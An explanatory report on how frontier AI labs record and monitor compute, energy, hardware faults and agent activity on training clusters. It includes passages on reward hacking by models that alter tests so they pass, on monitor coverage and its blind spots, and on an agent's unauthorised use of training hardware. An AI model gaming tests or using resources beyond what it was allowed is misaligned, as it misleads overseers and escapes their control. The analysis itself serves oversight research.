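# Do AI Developers Know What Their Training Runs Consume and Do? Monitoring of Compute and Experiments at Frontier Labs

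## What frontier developers run and what records it leaves

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, ByteDance and Alibaba, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They train and test these models on clusters, which are groups of thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, connected by a fast network in a data centre. Many teams share a cluster, and at any moment it may be running a months-long training job, many short experiments, tests of unfinished models, and sessions in which a model uses software tools on its own.

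Monitoring has to meet two different needs. Engineers want to know what each job consumes in chips, hours and electricity, because the hardware is scarce and often breaks. Safety staff want to know what the models inside those jobs do, because a model that can run commands can run ones nobody asked for. Observability is how far someone can work out a system's state and behaviour from the records it produces. A cluster's records can be very good for tracking resource use but poor for tracking what the models do.

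### The kinds of run

A run is one job on the cluster, whether training, an evaluation or an experiment. The largest are usually pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is old but unusually well documented. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama team reports training the model's 405 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips at once. Much less is public about the reasoning models that followed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that DeepSeek was the only developer of such models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute.

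Pretraining yields checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Post-training turns a checkpoint into something people can use. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of post-training, typically sampling 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and keeping the one a scoring model rated highest. Reinforcement learning is a more demanding form of post-training. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Meta preferred simpler methods in 2024 because it found more complex reinforcement learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale.

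Reinforcement learning matters for oversight because the model acts while it trains. If the task involves a command line or a browser, the model is already an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) long before anyone decides whether to release it. Some evaluations consist of exam questions, but others raise the same issue because they give a checkpoint access to a computer and score what it accomplishes.

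Most research decisions come from small experiments. Before the main Llama 3 run, Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters to find the best model size and data mixture. Each used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP (arithmetic operations, the usual unit of training compute). The main run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of these trials. Meta also tested small datasets by taking a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and training it on another 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the dataset being tested.

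Internal agents are the newest category. Developers use their own models inside the company, including models they never release, and now use them for research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They see possible roles for AI in all four, from a model that suggests hypotheses to whole teams of artificial researchers. An agent that can launch experiments makes the categories above harder to separate, because one session can start further runs, each with its own records.

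### One job, from request to chips

Meta's paper *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheduler that assigns researchers' jobs to hardware in the company's private cloud. At the time, the cloud had tens of regions, millions of machines and tens of thousands of GPUs, the type of accelerator most developers use. Meta used the same scheduler to train Llama 3 405B.

The researcher submits a workload without choosing a data centre. A workload contains several jobs, such as training the model, preparing data and evaluating the result. Each job splits into tasks, and each task runs in a container, a software compartment on a single machine. A global scheduler queues all waiting work across regions in order of priority. Regional schedulers then search their own machines in parallel and compute placement plans, and MAST picks the best one. A cluster manager starts the containers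 on the chosen machines and monitors their health. If a machine fails, the cluster manager restarts the workload from its last checkpoint on a replacement machine. When more urgent work arrives, MAST saves a checkpoint of a low-priority job and then evicts the job.

To do all this, the software had to track which team's quota each job drew on, the job's priority, the machines it occupied, and when it started and stopped. A developer with such a scheduler therefore has the data for a complete account of chip use. Every Meta training job used at least one full GPU, so the account did not need to split any GPU between jobs.

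MAST was designed to keep expensive hardware busy, and it reduced high-priority demand for GPUs in the most overloaded region from 2.63 times the supply to 0.98 times. Teams that exceed their quota may still submit jobs at the lowest priority, and Choudhury and colleagues report that this experimental work keeps the training clusters fully utilised at all times. This makes oversight harder, because an unauthorised job would take the place of another low-priority job instead of appearing as extra load. The scheduler also handles resource requests without requiring information about what the code in a container is for.

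### The layers of record

A job leaves traces in several systems, which different teams usually own and which they built for different reasons.

| Record | What staff can learn from it | What they cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware telemetry: power draw, utilisation, errors, traffic between chips | Whether the chips are working, how hard, and which one is failing | What the computation is for |
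| Scheduler and billing records | Who requested which chips, for how long, on whose budget | What the code did after it started |
| Experiment tracker: settings, loss and reward at each step | Whether training is going to plan, and how one run compares with another | How the model earned its score |
| Network logs | Which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data moved | The reason for the contact and, with encrypted traffic, usually its content |
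| Identity logs | Which account or key opened which system | Whether a person or an agent was using the account |
| Transcripts: an agent's reasoning, tool calls and outputs | What the agent wrote, what it tried and what came back | Whether the written reasoning matches what drove the action, and any effects that the tools did not report |

Telemetry, the measurements that machines and software send automatically, is probably the most mature of these, since a single faulty chip can halt a training run that uses thousands. But its records can be temporary. During the Llama 3 run, Meta's engineers used a "flight recorder" that logged communication between chips in a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new entries replace the oldest. The software copied the contents out automatically when communication stalled. This is a sensible design for diagnosing stalls, but it would leave no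 record a month later of what an uneventful job had been doing.

Transcripts are the only layer in the table with much information about intentions. A transcript from training is usually called a rollout. Chan and colleagues argue that AI systems' work is easier to audit than a person's because the systems produce logs, chains of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers) and other intermediate outputs, and that agents can be monitored continuously in ways employees would find unacceptable. They also give reasons why the work could be harder to oversee. Automated researchers can generate more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people can review, and researchers who hand over the practical work may lose the detailed knowledge they would need to spot an error.

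Many questions can only be answered with records from two or more layers. A network log might show a training machine contacting an unfamiliar address at 03:00. To find out why, an investigator has to match the machine and the time to a job in the scheduler's records, and then match the job to a transcript. Sisodia (2026) claims in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* that no existing system connects signals across layers. The evidence for this claim is thin, because it comes from a short survey of five research papers, several of them about deployed models, and developers may well have internal tools they have not described publicly. Still, the claim is consistent with how these records came about, since each system was designed for its own users.

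### What a healthy curve leaves out

Researchers monitor a training run mostly by watching curves in an experiment tracker. In pretraining, the curve shows loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token and should fall during the run. In reinforcement learning, it shows average reward, which should rise. Both curves are good for catching numerical problems in a run.

Loss is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. The Llama team points out that the usual scaling laws predict loss but not performance on particular tests, so it fitted a second relationship that predicts accuracy from loss on the correct answers.

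The gap is wider for reward. Suppose the task is to repair a program, and the grader gives 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. If the grader looks only at the test results, an attempt that fixes the fault and an attempt that alters the tests so that they always pass both score 1. In a batch of 1,000 attempts with 600 honest repairs and 20 altered tests, the tracker records an average reward of 0.62, the same as it would for 620 honest repairs. Training reinforces whatever scored well, so tampering may become more common while the average reward keeps rising, and a researcher who sees only the reward curve could mistake this for improvement.

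Better graders help, but each captures only part of what the developer wants. When Meta selected data for post-training, it scored examples with a reward model and also asked a Llama model to rate them. The Llama team reports high rates of disagreement between the two. The scores measured quality rather than cheating, so they show only that two reasonable measures of quality can differ on the same examples.

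Someone has to look at the attempt itself to learn how a model earned a reward. Sisodia summarises work at OpenAI that tested whether monitors (programs that read transcripts or telemetry and raise alerts) could detect behaviour such as a model tampering with test cases instead of solving the problem. Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in nearly all settings than those that saw only the actions.

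### Two ways to count training compute

Consumption is easier to establish than behaviour, and there are two standard methods. The first counts the arithmetic that the model requires:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of AI models, explains the factor of six on its methods page (Epoch AI's *Estimation*). To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to six. The rule holds for dense models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which use every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, one counts only the active ones.

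The second method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × MFU

An accelerator-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into the model's necessary computation. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical MFU for large training runs. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

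For Llama 3.1 405B all the inputs are public. The first method gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is also the figure the Llama team reports. For the second, Meta (2024), in the model card that accompanied the release, puts training time at 30.84 million H100-hours. NVIDIA, in a benchmarking guide for the same model, lists the chip's peak as 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format for which Meta reports its utilisation. The Llama team measured 400 × 10¹² per chip on 16,384 chips, or about 40% of that peak. The result is

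(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about 16% more than the first.

Two things explain most of the gap. The factor of six leaves out attention, the part of the computation in which the model relates each token to those before it. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one 8,192-token training sequence, about 9% more than the factor of six gives. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, this raises the first estimate to 4.1 × 10²⁵. The hours also include time when the chips were reserved but not training, for instance during restarts after hardware failures. The Llama team says that more than 90% of elapsed time went into useful training. Subtracting up to a tenth lowers the second estimate to between 4.0 and 4.4 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the corrected first estimate.

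Some uncertainty remains because MFU varied from 43% on 8,192 chips to 38% in the stage with very long sequences, and because Meta does not divide its hours by stage, so they may include some post-training. But a 16% discrepancy is small by the field's standards. The EU's guidelines for AI providers allow a 30% error, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

Outsiders rarely have inputs this good. Someone who knew Meta's GPU-hours but had to assume an MFU between 30% and 50% would estimate between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in its analysis of what drives growth in training compute, so it prefers to count operations when it can.

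Erben and colleagues propose checking whether the two methods agree as one way to verify a developer's declared figure. This check is weaker if the developer supplies all the inputs. MFU is itself an operation count divided by time and peak rate, so a company that multiplies its hours by its own MFU largely reproduces its original count. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the hours came from a cloud provider's records and the utilisation from comparable runs elsewhere.

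Both formulas also describe a single run, and there is dispute over what else to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to include abandoned branches, evaluations, dataset creation and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from. They cite DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million, excluding the stronger model that had taught it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended leaving out discarded branches, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole. They would exempt work that serves only to reduce risks to society, so that accounting rules do not discourage it. Inside a company, the scheduler's records already cover all of this work, including abandoned branches, but they may lack a reliable label for each job's purpose.

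### From power to energy

Energy follows from the same hours. One multiplies the power of each chip by the number of chips and the time they ran, then adds two overheads: the rest of the server, and the cooling and other losses of the building. Epoch AI uses 1.82 for the server, because an eight-chip H100 machine is rated at 10.2 kilowatts while its chips account for 5.6, and 1.08 for a modern facility in 2025. With 700 watts per H100, the Llama run comes to

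30.84 million hours × 0.7 kW × 1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 42 million kilowatt-hours,

of which the chips themselves account for about 22 million. This is closer to a ceiling than a measurement, since 700 watts is the chip's maximum rating and real draw varies with the work. Meta describes the power figure in its model card as peak capacity adjusted for the efficiency of the facility, yet the number it prints is 700 watts, the same as the bare rating. A developer with meters on its racks can replace the assumptions with readings. The readings would reveal a large computation that nobody had declared, but not whether it was training, evaluation or something else.

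### From a stored record to a response

No one could read all of this material, so developers rely on monitors, many of which are language models. Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor examines, and a coverage figure means little unless we know how activity is measured. If Meta ran a hundred experiments at the top of its size range alongside its main run, a monitor that examined only the main run would cover 97% of the computation but 1% of the runs. The share of computation is the useful figure for controlling costs. For detecting unexpected behaviour by agents, the share of transcripts or tool calls is more informative than either.

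Detection delay is the time from an event until someone responsible understands it. An unread alert does not end the delay. If there was no alert, a developer that kept records may still find the event through a retrospective review, which searches those records for things nobody noticed at the time.

Attribution means linking a recorded action to the run, model, checkpoint and person responsible. It is harder for models than for ordinary software. In reinforcement learning the weights keep changing, so a transcript must record the checkpoint to be tied to a particular version of the model. When an agent works under a researcher's account, the identity logs record its actions under the researcher's name.

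Four questions can then be asked of any incident:

1. Did some system record the event?
2. Did a person or a monitor examine the record?
3. Did someone understand what it meant?
4. Did anyone act on it?

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to the next is no. Sisodia describes a test environment for AI agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems. The agents all examined the same metrics, traces and logs, but some understood them well enough to find the cause far more often than others. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, which closely matches the last two questions. They add that an organisation with the expertise and tools to do both may still forgo oversight because of cost or negligence.

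## Hardware monitoring in large training runs at Meta and ByteDance

One faulty chip can halt a large pretraining run because training is usually synchronous, meaning every chip must finish its share of a step and exchange results with the others before any can begin the next. Meta and ByteDance have both published detailed accounts of how often faulty chips halt their runs and how their software responds.

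### How often training stops

The best-known figures come from Meta and are more than two years old. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers 54 days of pretraining for the 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100s. The job was interrupted 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for work such as firmware upgrades and dataset changes. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the rest.

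Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give newer figures from a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 machines per day. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, if each machine held eight GPUs. Productive time, the share of elapsed time that goes into useful training, rose from just over 90% to between 95% and 97%. The causes changed as well:

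| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3 405B (419 in total) | Later Meta job (678 in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the machine's internal data bus | none listed | 122 (18%) |
| Communication timeouts | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
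| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Silent data corruption (the later count includes other numerical faults) | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Everything else | 65 (16%) | 127 (19%) |

These percentages are calculated from the counts. The Llama 3 paper gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 is 35%. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the later drop to fixes for particular faults and a policy of quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs.

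Such gains can disappear at larger scale. With 100,000 GPUs, Meta estimates one failure every 18 minutes. A full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. To reduce this loss, Meta divided the job into several copies of the model, each training on its own share of the data, and restarted only the copy that contained the failed machine. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised productive time to 80%.

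### Finding the faulty machine

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the software that keeps ByteDance's training jobs running. In three months, the company's training platform ran 778,135 language-model training jobs, more than 8,000 a day, with about 55,000 incidents. In 72% of the incidents, an error message or similar signal gave a clear clue to the cause. Another 17% were restarts that engineers ordered to change code or data. In the remaining 11%, a job hung, slowed down or began producing invalid numbers, with no clear sign of the cause.

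ByteRobust queries each machine every few seconds. It detects a crashed operating system within 2 seconds, a missing GPU within 10 and a dead network card within 30. Without these checks, the training software would wait about 10 minutes for a timeout. If the evidence clearly points to one machine, ByteRobust removes it and brings in a standby. Otherwise it stops the job and runs diagnostic tests. If every test passes, it restarts the job in case the fault was temporary. If the restart fails, it restores an earlier version of the code. As a last resort, it replays part of the job on different groups of machines. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine after a live check resolved 32.5% of failures, a plain restart resolved 22.7%, a return to older code resolved 9.2%, and 1.2% needed the replay.

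A hung job is harder to diagnose because it writes no log entries until a timeout expires, after 30 or 60 minutes. ByteRobust treats ten minutes without network traffic between GPUs as a warning. It then captures a stack trace (a list of the functions the process is executing) from every training process and groups identical traces. Most machines should be waiting at the same point, so ByteRobust treats the largest groups as healthy and looks for what the outliers have in common. The outliers often belong to one set of machines that hold successive parts of the model. ByteRobust removes the whole set, which might be eight machines of which one or two are faulty.

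In one case, a job hung during an evaluation. ByteRobust removed six machines and training resumed. Engineers then needed several days of stress tests to establish that two of the six had defective cores. Acting before finding the cause is sensible for hardware faults, since removing a few healthy machines does little harm. But it would be a poor way to handle a safety incident if a restart removed the symptom and nobody went back for the cause.

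ByteRobust was built to keep training runs productive, and on 9,600 GPUs it kept a three-month run of a model with more than 70 billion parameters productive for up to 97% of the time. It also stores every change engineers make to the training code in a database, which would help anyone who later needed to trace an event to a particular version of the code.

To diagnose hangs, Meta uses a tool that collects data every 5 to 20 seconds on which communication exchanges each GPU has joined and completed. The tool then follows the chain of waiting GPUs to the one holding up the rest. When Salpekar and colleagues tested it by injecting about 1,500 failures, it identified the right machine in 97.8% of cases and produced a shortlist in the others. Like the flight recorder in the Llama 3 run, the tool keeps its records only temporarily.

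All of these results concern pretraining. Fault tolerance is less mature for reinforcement learning, which assigns different roles to different GPUs. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes its system as the first to protect all of those roles and reports 80% productive time when training an 8-billion-parameter model on a mathematics task.

### Silent data corruption

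Some hardware faults raise no error. Meta (2025) explains on its engineering blog that in silent data corruption, a chip miscalculates without leaving a detectable trace, often because of a defect in the silicon. The run then continues with the wrong number.

The source of a calculation error is hard to find because the chips average their results. Suppose four chips each calculate how far to adjust one parameter and get 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. They exchange these values and all apply the average, 0.2. If the last chip returns 6.2 by mistake, all four apply an average of 1.7, and nothing in that number shows which chip was wrong. The error enters the weights, later steps build on it, and the next checkpoint saves it. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, warns that a checkpoint can be intact as a file and still contain a corrupted model, so restarting from it may bring the fault back.

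*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) paired faulty machines with healthy ones and found that engineers can miss corruption if they monitor only the loss, although in extreme cases it makes the loss jump and ruins the model.

Repeating the calculation is more reliable. If the software keeps the data, the random numbers and the method of calculation the same, healthy chips should produce identical results. ByteRobust uses this to search for a bad machine in two rounds. For example, if machine 13 is faulty in a set of 24 numbered 0 to 23, the first round replays the job on six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The second round regroups the machines so that those in each group are six numbers apart, and the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails, leaving machine 13 as the only one in both failed groups.

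Meta built a similar tool, which runs the same training steps on single machines and compares the resulting checkpoints. Its engineers traced the 37 numerical interruptions in the later job to seven machines, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which machine held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

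Google has published the most useful rates of silent corruption. *Gemini* (2023) reported that Google expected it to affect training every week or two. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) described software that immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. The software repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700. The true rate could be higher, because the software did not repeat steps that looked normal.

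Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate from Google's data centres that about 1,000 chips per million can corrupt data silently. They also added checks to thousands of training workloads on accelerators known to be defective. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours, or one per chip every 45 days. If both figures held for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators and nobody had removed the defective ones, about 100 chips would together produce two wrong outputs a day. This calculation is rough, since the first figure covers processors of all kinds and the second is a median, but it suggests that developers should expect such errors in a large run.

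Testing catches only some of the defective chips. On one server platform at Google, a few days of tests before deployment found 12% of the defective machines that the company eventually identified. ByteDance found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool detects 70% of cases. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back for detailed analysis, and manufacturers cannot reproduce the fault in 36% of those. Limiting the damage may take fewer resources. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) describes a method that flags suspicious updates and recomputes the latest step. It worked in experiments on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but frontier models are hundreds of times larger.

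### Power and energy

Chips that work in step raise and lower their power draw together. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's draw falls by about 80% almost instantly when it pauses to communicate. During the Llama 3 run, Meta found that consumption across the data centre could change by tens of megawatts at once when tens of thousands of GPUs waited for a checkpoint together, or when the whole job started or stopped.

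*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta manages power at a newer 150-megawatt site with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Software records the load on each power-delivery device every second and averages the readings over seven seconds. When a device approaches 97% of its limit, the software gradually lowers the power allowance of the GPUs that device supplies. Meta first had to correct the readings, because the power supplies in its racks consistently report more power than the racks draw. Engineers compared the readings with those from an oscilloscope and from sensors further up the supply line, and found that the 70th percentile of each minute's readings gave the best match.

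Meta smooths out the swings in power draw by having GPUs do meaningless arithmetic while they wait. This can use nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. It also makes power readings less informative, because a waiting GPU can draw almost as much power as one that is training.

At full load, a 150-megawatt site would use 3.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. Published figures for individual runs are much harder to find. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) could obtain or derive GPU-hours for only 26% of the models in Epoch AI's database. *Expert Assessment* (2025) notes that Mistral, a French developer, assessed the environmental impact of running its Large 2 model but did not publish the energy consumption.

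Two reports from 2026 show how much energy estimates depend on the method. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) estimates 1.42 GWh for pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model over about 1.05 million GPU-hours, and 1.95 GWh for all the final training runs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers a family of open Swiss models, reports only 1.1 GWh for almost twice as many GPU-hours as that pretraining run. *Apertus 1.5* multiplies GPU-hours by an assumed 560 watts per chip module, while *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* counts the energy of the data centre, which works out at about 1,360 watts per GPU. Applying Epoch AI's overheads to an H100 at its maximum rated power gives nearly the same figure, so the estimate may rest on similar assumptions. The chips differ, but most of the gap between the two reports probably comes from what each one included.

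Both reports also show that the main training run can account for only a small share of a project's compute. The Apertus project received 9 million GPU-hours in total, more than four times the amount behind the 1.1 GWh estimate. That estimate excludes post-training, evaluation and smaller experiments. Generating synthetic training data for the 32-billion-parameter model took another 4.9 million GPU-hours, on AMD chips that are not directly comparable.

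### Unintended work on healthy machines

Developers built this telemetry to reduce downtime and cost. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's account of adding AMD chips to its fleet, lists three reliability measures that Meta tracks for both chip suppliers: how often training fails, machines become unexpectedly unavailable, and staff replace hardware. A training job could do well on all three measures and still compute something its owners did not intend.

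Ordinary mistakes can get past the usual training metrics. *Plumbline* (2026) examines 61 training problems, 32 of them silent. In one, 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values while the loss looked normal. Only one of the silent problems was found first by checks on whether training was converging, while checks that compared each part of the training process with a reference found 29. Models that exploit their reward are just as hard to spot from the usual metrics, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends separate human judgements of quality to detect them.

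ByteRobust's stack-trace analysis and Wang's system both find faulty machines by looking for ones that differ from their peers, which assumes that most machines are healthy. If every machine in a job runs the same unwanted computation, neither method has an outlier to find. The chips and network are still busy, and the job may well finish on time. When Alibaba's ROME agent made unauthorised use of training hardware, the alerts came from a firewall.

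## How OpenAI's compute divides by purpose, and how Anthropic counts work led by AI

A developer can recognise a computation as unintended only if it knows what its chips were supposed to be doing. Scheduler and billing records help, but a team that builds reasoning models may use one budget for training runs, tests and the agents that write its code. Outsiders know much less. Public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An outside estimate of OpenAI's spending and Anthropic's own count of the work its models lead are among the more detailed sources available.

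### OpenAI's compute spending in 2024

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI had divided its compute spending in 2024. OpenAI rented nearly all its compute from cloud companies at the time, so its cloud bills covered almost everything it ran. The totals came from reports in The Information and The New York Times, which drew on documents OpenAI had shared with investors. They were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over 'multiple years'". Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI may have spent more on research in 2024 than it booked. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and raised the research figure to $2 billion. It then combined training and research into $5 billion for research and development (R&D), because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates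 the two.

It then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, the runs that directly produced a released model. To allow for the delay between training and release, it counted models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly spring 2024 and the end of March 2025. It left out "derisking runs", the experiments that prepare for a final run.

The largest item was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about its training cluster than about its training FLOP, so it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the price per chip-hour. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a total of about $130 million, the high ends give $1.2 billion, and the geometric midpoints give about $390 million. For the other models, Epoch AI started from estimates of training FLOP. Its estimate for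 GPT-4o was between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost roughly $14 million to $70 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

Epoch AI later summarised the result as about $500 million for all the final runs, or roughly 10% of R&D compute. Together with inference, the estimate divides as follows:

| Use of compute, 2024 | Estimated spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
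| Other R&D: experiments, synthetic data, basic research, unreleased models | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The finding that final runs took a minority of R&D compute is much firmer than the 10% figure, because even the highest estimate for GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of $5 billion. The middle row is the least certain because Epoch AI obtained it by subtraction. If OpenAI completed a large training run and never released the model, that row would include its cost along with the cost of thousands of small experiments.

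The totals also have weaknesses. The investor documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI considers the overall level plausible, since OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and was widely reported to be losing a lot of money.

A reported training cost depends heavily on which work it includes. The cost of under $6 million that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 covered the final run but not earlier experiments. If that run had made up a tenth of DeepSeek's R&D compute, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's final runs, the full cost would have been nearer $60 million. There is no good reason to expect the same ratio at both companies, though. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*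 points out that a rival could match a leading model much more cheaply once it knew which methods had worked. It would still be a mistake to compare DeepSeek's $6 million with OpenAI's $5 billion, or to treat a legal threshold for one model's training compute as a measure of all the compute used to develop it.

The 2024 split is also old. Epoch AI reports in its guide to who uses AI chips that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Agents working inside the company used little or no compute in 2024 but may now use a large amount.

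### Sorting compute by purpose

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Some require controlled experiments, such as testing whether a company's oversight would catch a model told to sabotage its work. Others rely on staff surveys, software that logs how researchers spend their time, or lists of actions AI systems may take without human approval. Metric 12 would track how a company splits its compute, measured in FLOP, among seven uses: pretraining, mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training), post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference means running models for the company's own staff and agents.

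Metric 12 is mainly meant to detect automation of research, since internal inference should grow if AI systems take over more of the work. It would also grow if the company were just getting bigger, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with the compute that serves customers. They warn that this comparison could still mislead, because customer demand, investor pressure and more efficient models also change the ratio.

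They rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high, since compute is "likely to be meticulously tracked" to control costs and plan infrastructure. A pretraining run, for example, takes months of planning and needs dedicated hardware. They see categorising what the compute is used for as the main difficulty.

This is an outside judgement, since the lead author works at GovAI, a policy research organisation, and the paper offers no internal accounts as evidence. The labs' disclosures mostly support it. Meta's scheduler has to track the quota and priority of every job. OpenAI gave its investors separate figures for training, research and inference, so its accounts have at least those broad categories, though these may follow accounting rules more than technical ones.

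OpenAI also provides some support for the claim that categorising compute is hard. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its 2026 post about measuring progress in pretraining, acknowledges that algorithmic progress "can blur the distinction between training phases". The post still says that creating a model can be separated from the later work of drawing out particular abilities. If so, pretraining should remain fairly easy to label, and the difficulty will mostly be in labelling the work that follows.

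Anthropic has gone further by publishing a division by purpose, although only between safety and everything else. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute went to safety work in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. For R&D driven by AI, the share was about 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic classified compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. This makes the safety figures conservative, but it also shows that Anthropic had enough mixed cases to need a rule for them.

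Safety work took 12% of Anthropic's AI-driven compute that week and 6% of its total R&D compute. If the AI-driven compute is part of that total, its safety compute cannot exceed all the safety compute, so AI-driven work can have used at most about half of the total. Anthropic must have had some way of telling which compute was AI-driven to calculate the 12%. A developer that can do this for one week could presumably do it for every week, although the effort required may depend on how much of the sorting is automatic.

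Even when a figure is published, press accounts can differ on what it covers. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6–12% as spending on "safety monitoring". Monitoring agents is a much narrower activity than safety research. The figure more likely covers safety research as a whole, since the other press accounts describe it that way and Anthropic's own caveat about the figures concerns safety research.

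### One job in several categories

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out whether a new dataset improves a model's coding. The agent writes the code, launches a training experiment on 64 chips for 10 hours, and then has a second model grade the results on 8 chips for 5 hours. Running the agent itself takes another 10 accelerator-hours. The whole job comes to 690 accelerator-hours, and several labels would be reasonable:

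| Rule for labelling | Experimentation | Post-training | Evaluation | Internal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each program is doing | 640 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| The same, but the grader counts as internal use of a model | 640 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| What started the work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 690 |
| What the result was used for, if the trained model goes into a product | 0 | 640 | 40 | 10 |

The share of the job counted as internal inference ranges from 1% to 100% depending on the rule. The first rule is probably the easiest to automate, since the scheduler can identify which program each container runs. But under that rule, 93% of the job counts as experimentation, just as it would if a person had written and launched the code. Metric 12 could therefore miss a great deal of automation if agents use most of their compute for experiments and little for their own reasoning. Under the fourth rule, nobody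 knows the right label until weeks later, when someone decides whether to use the model.

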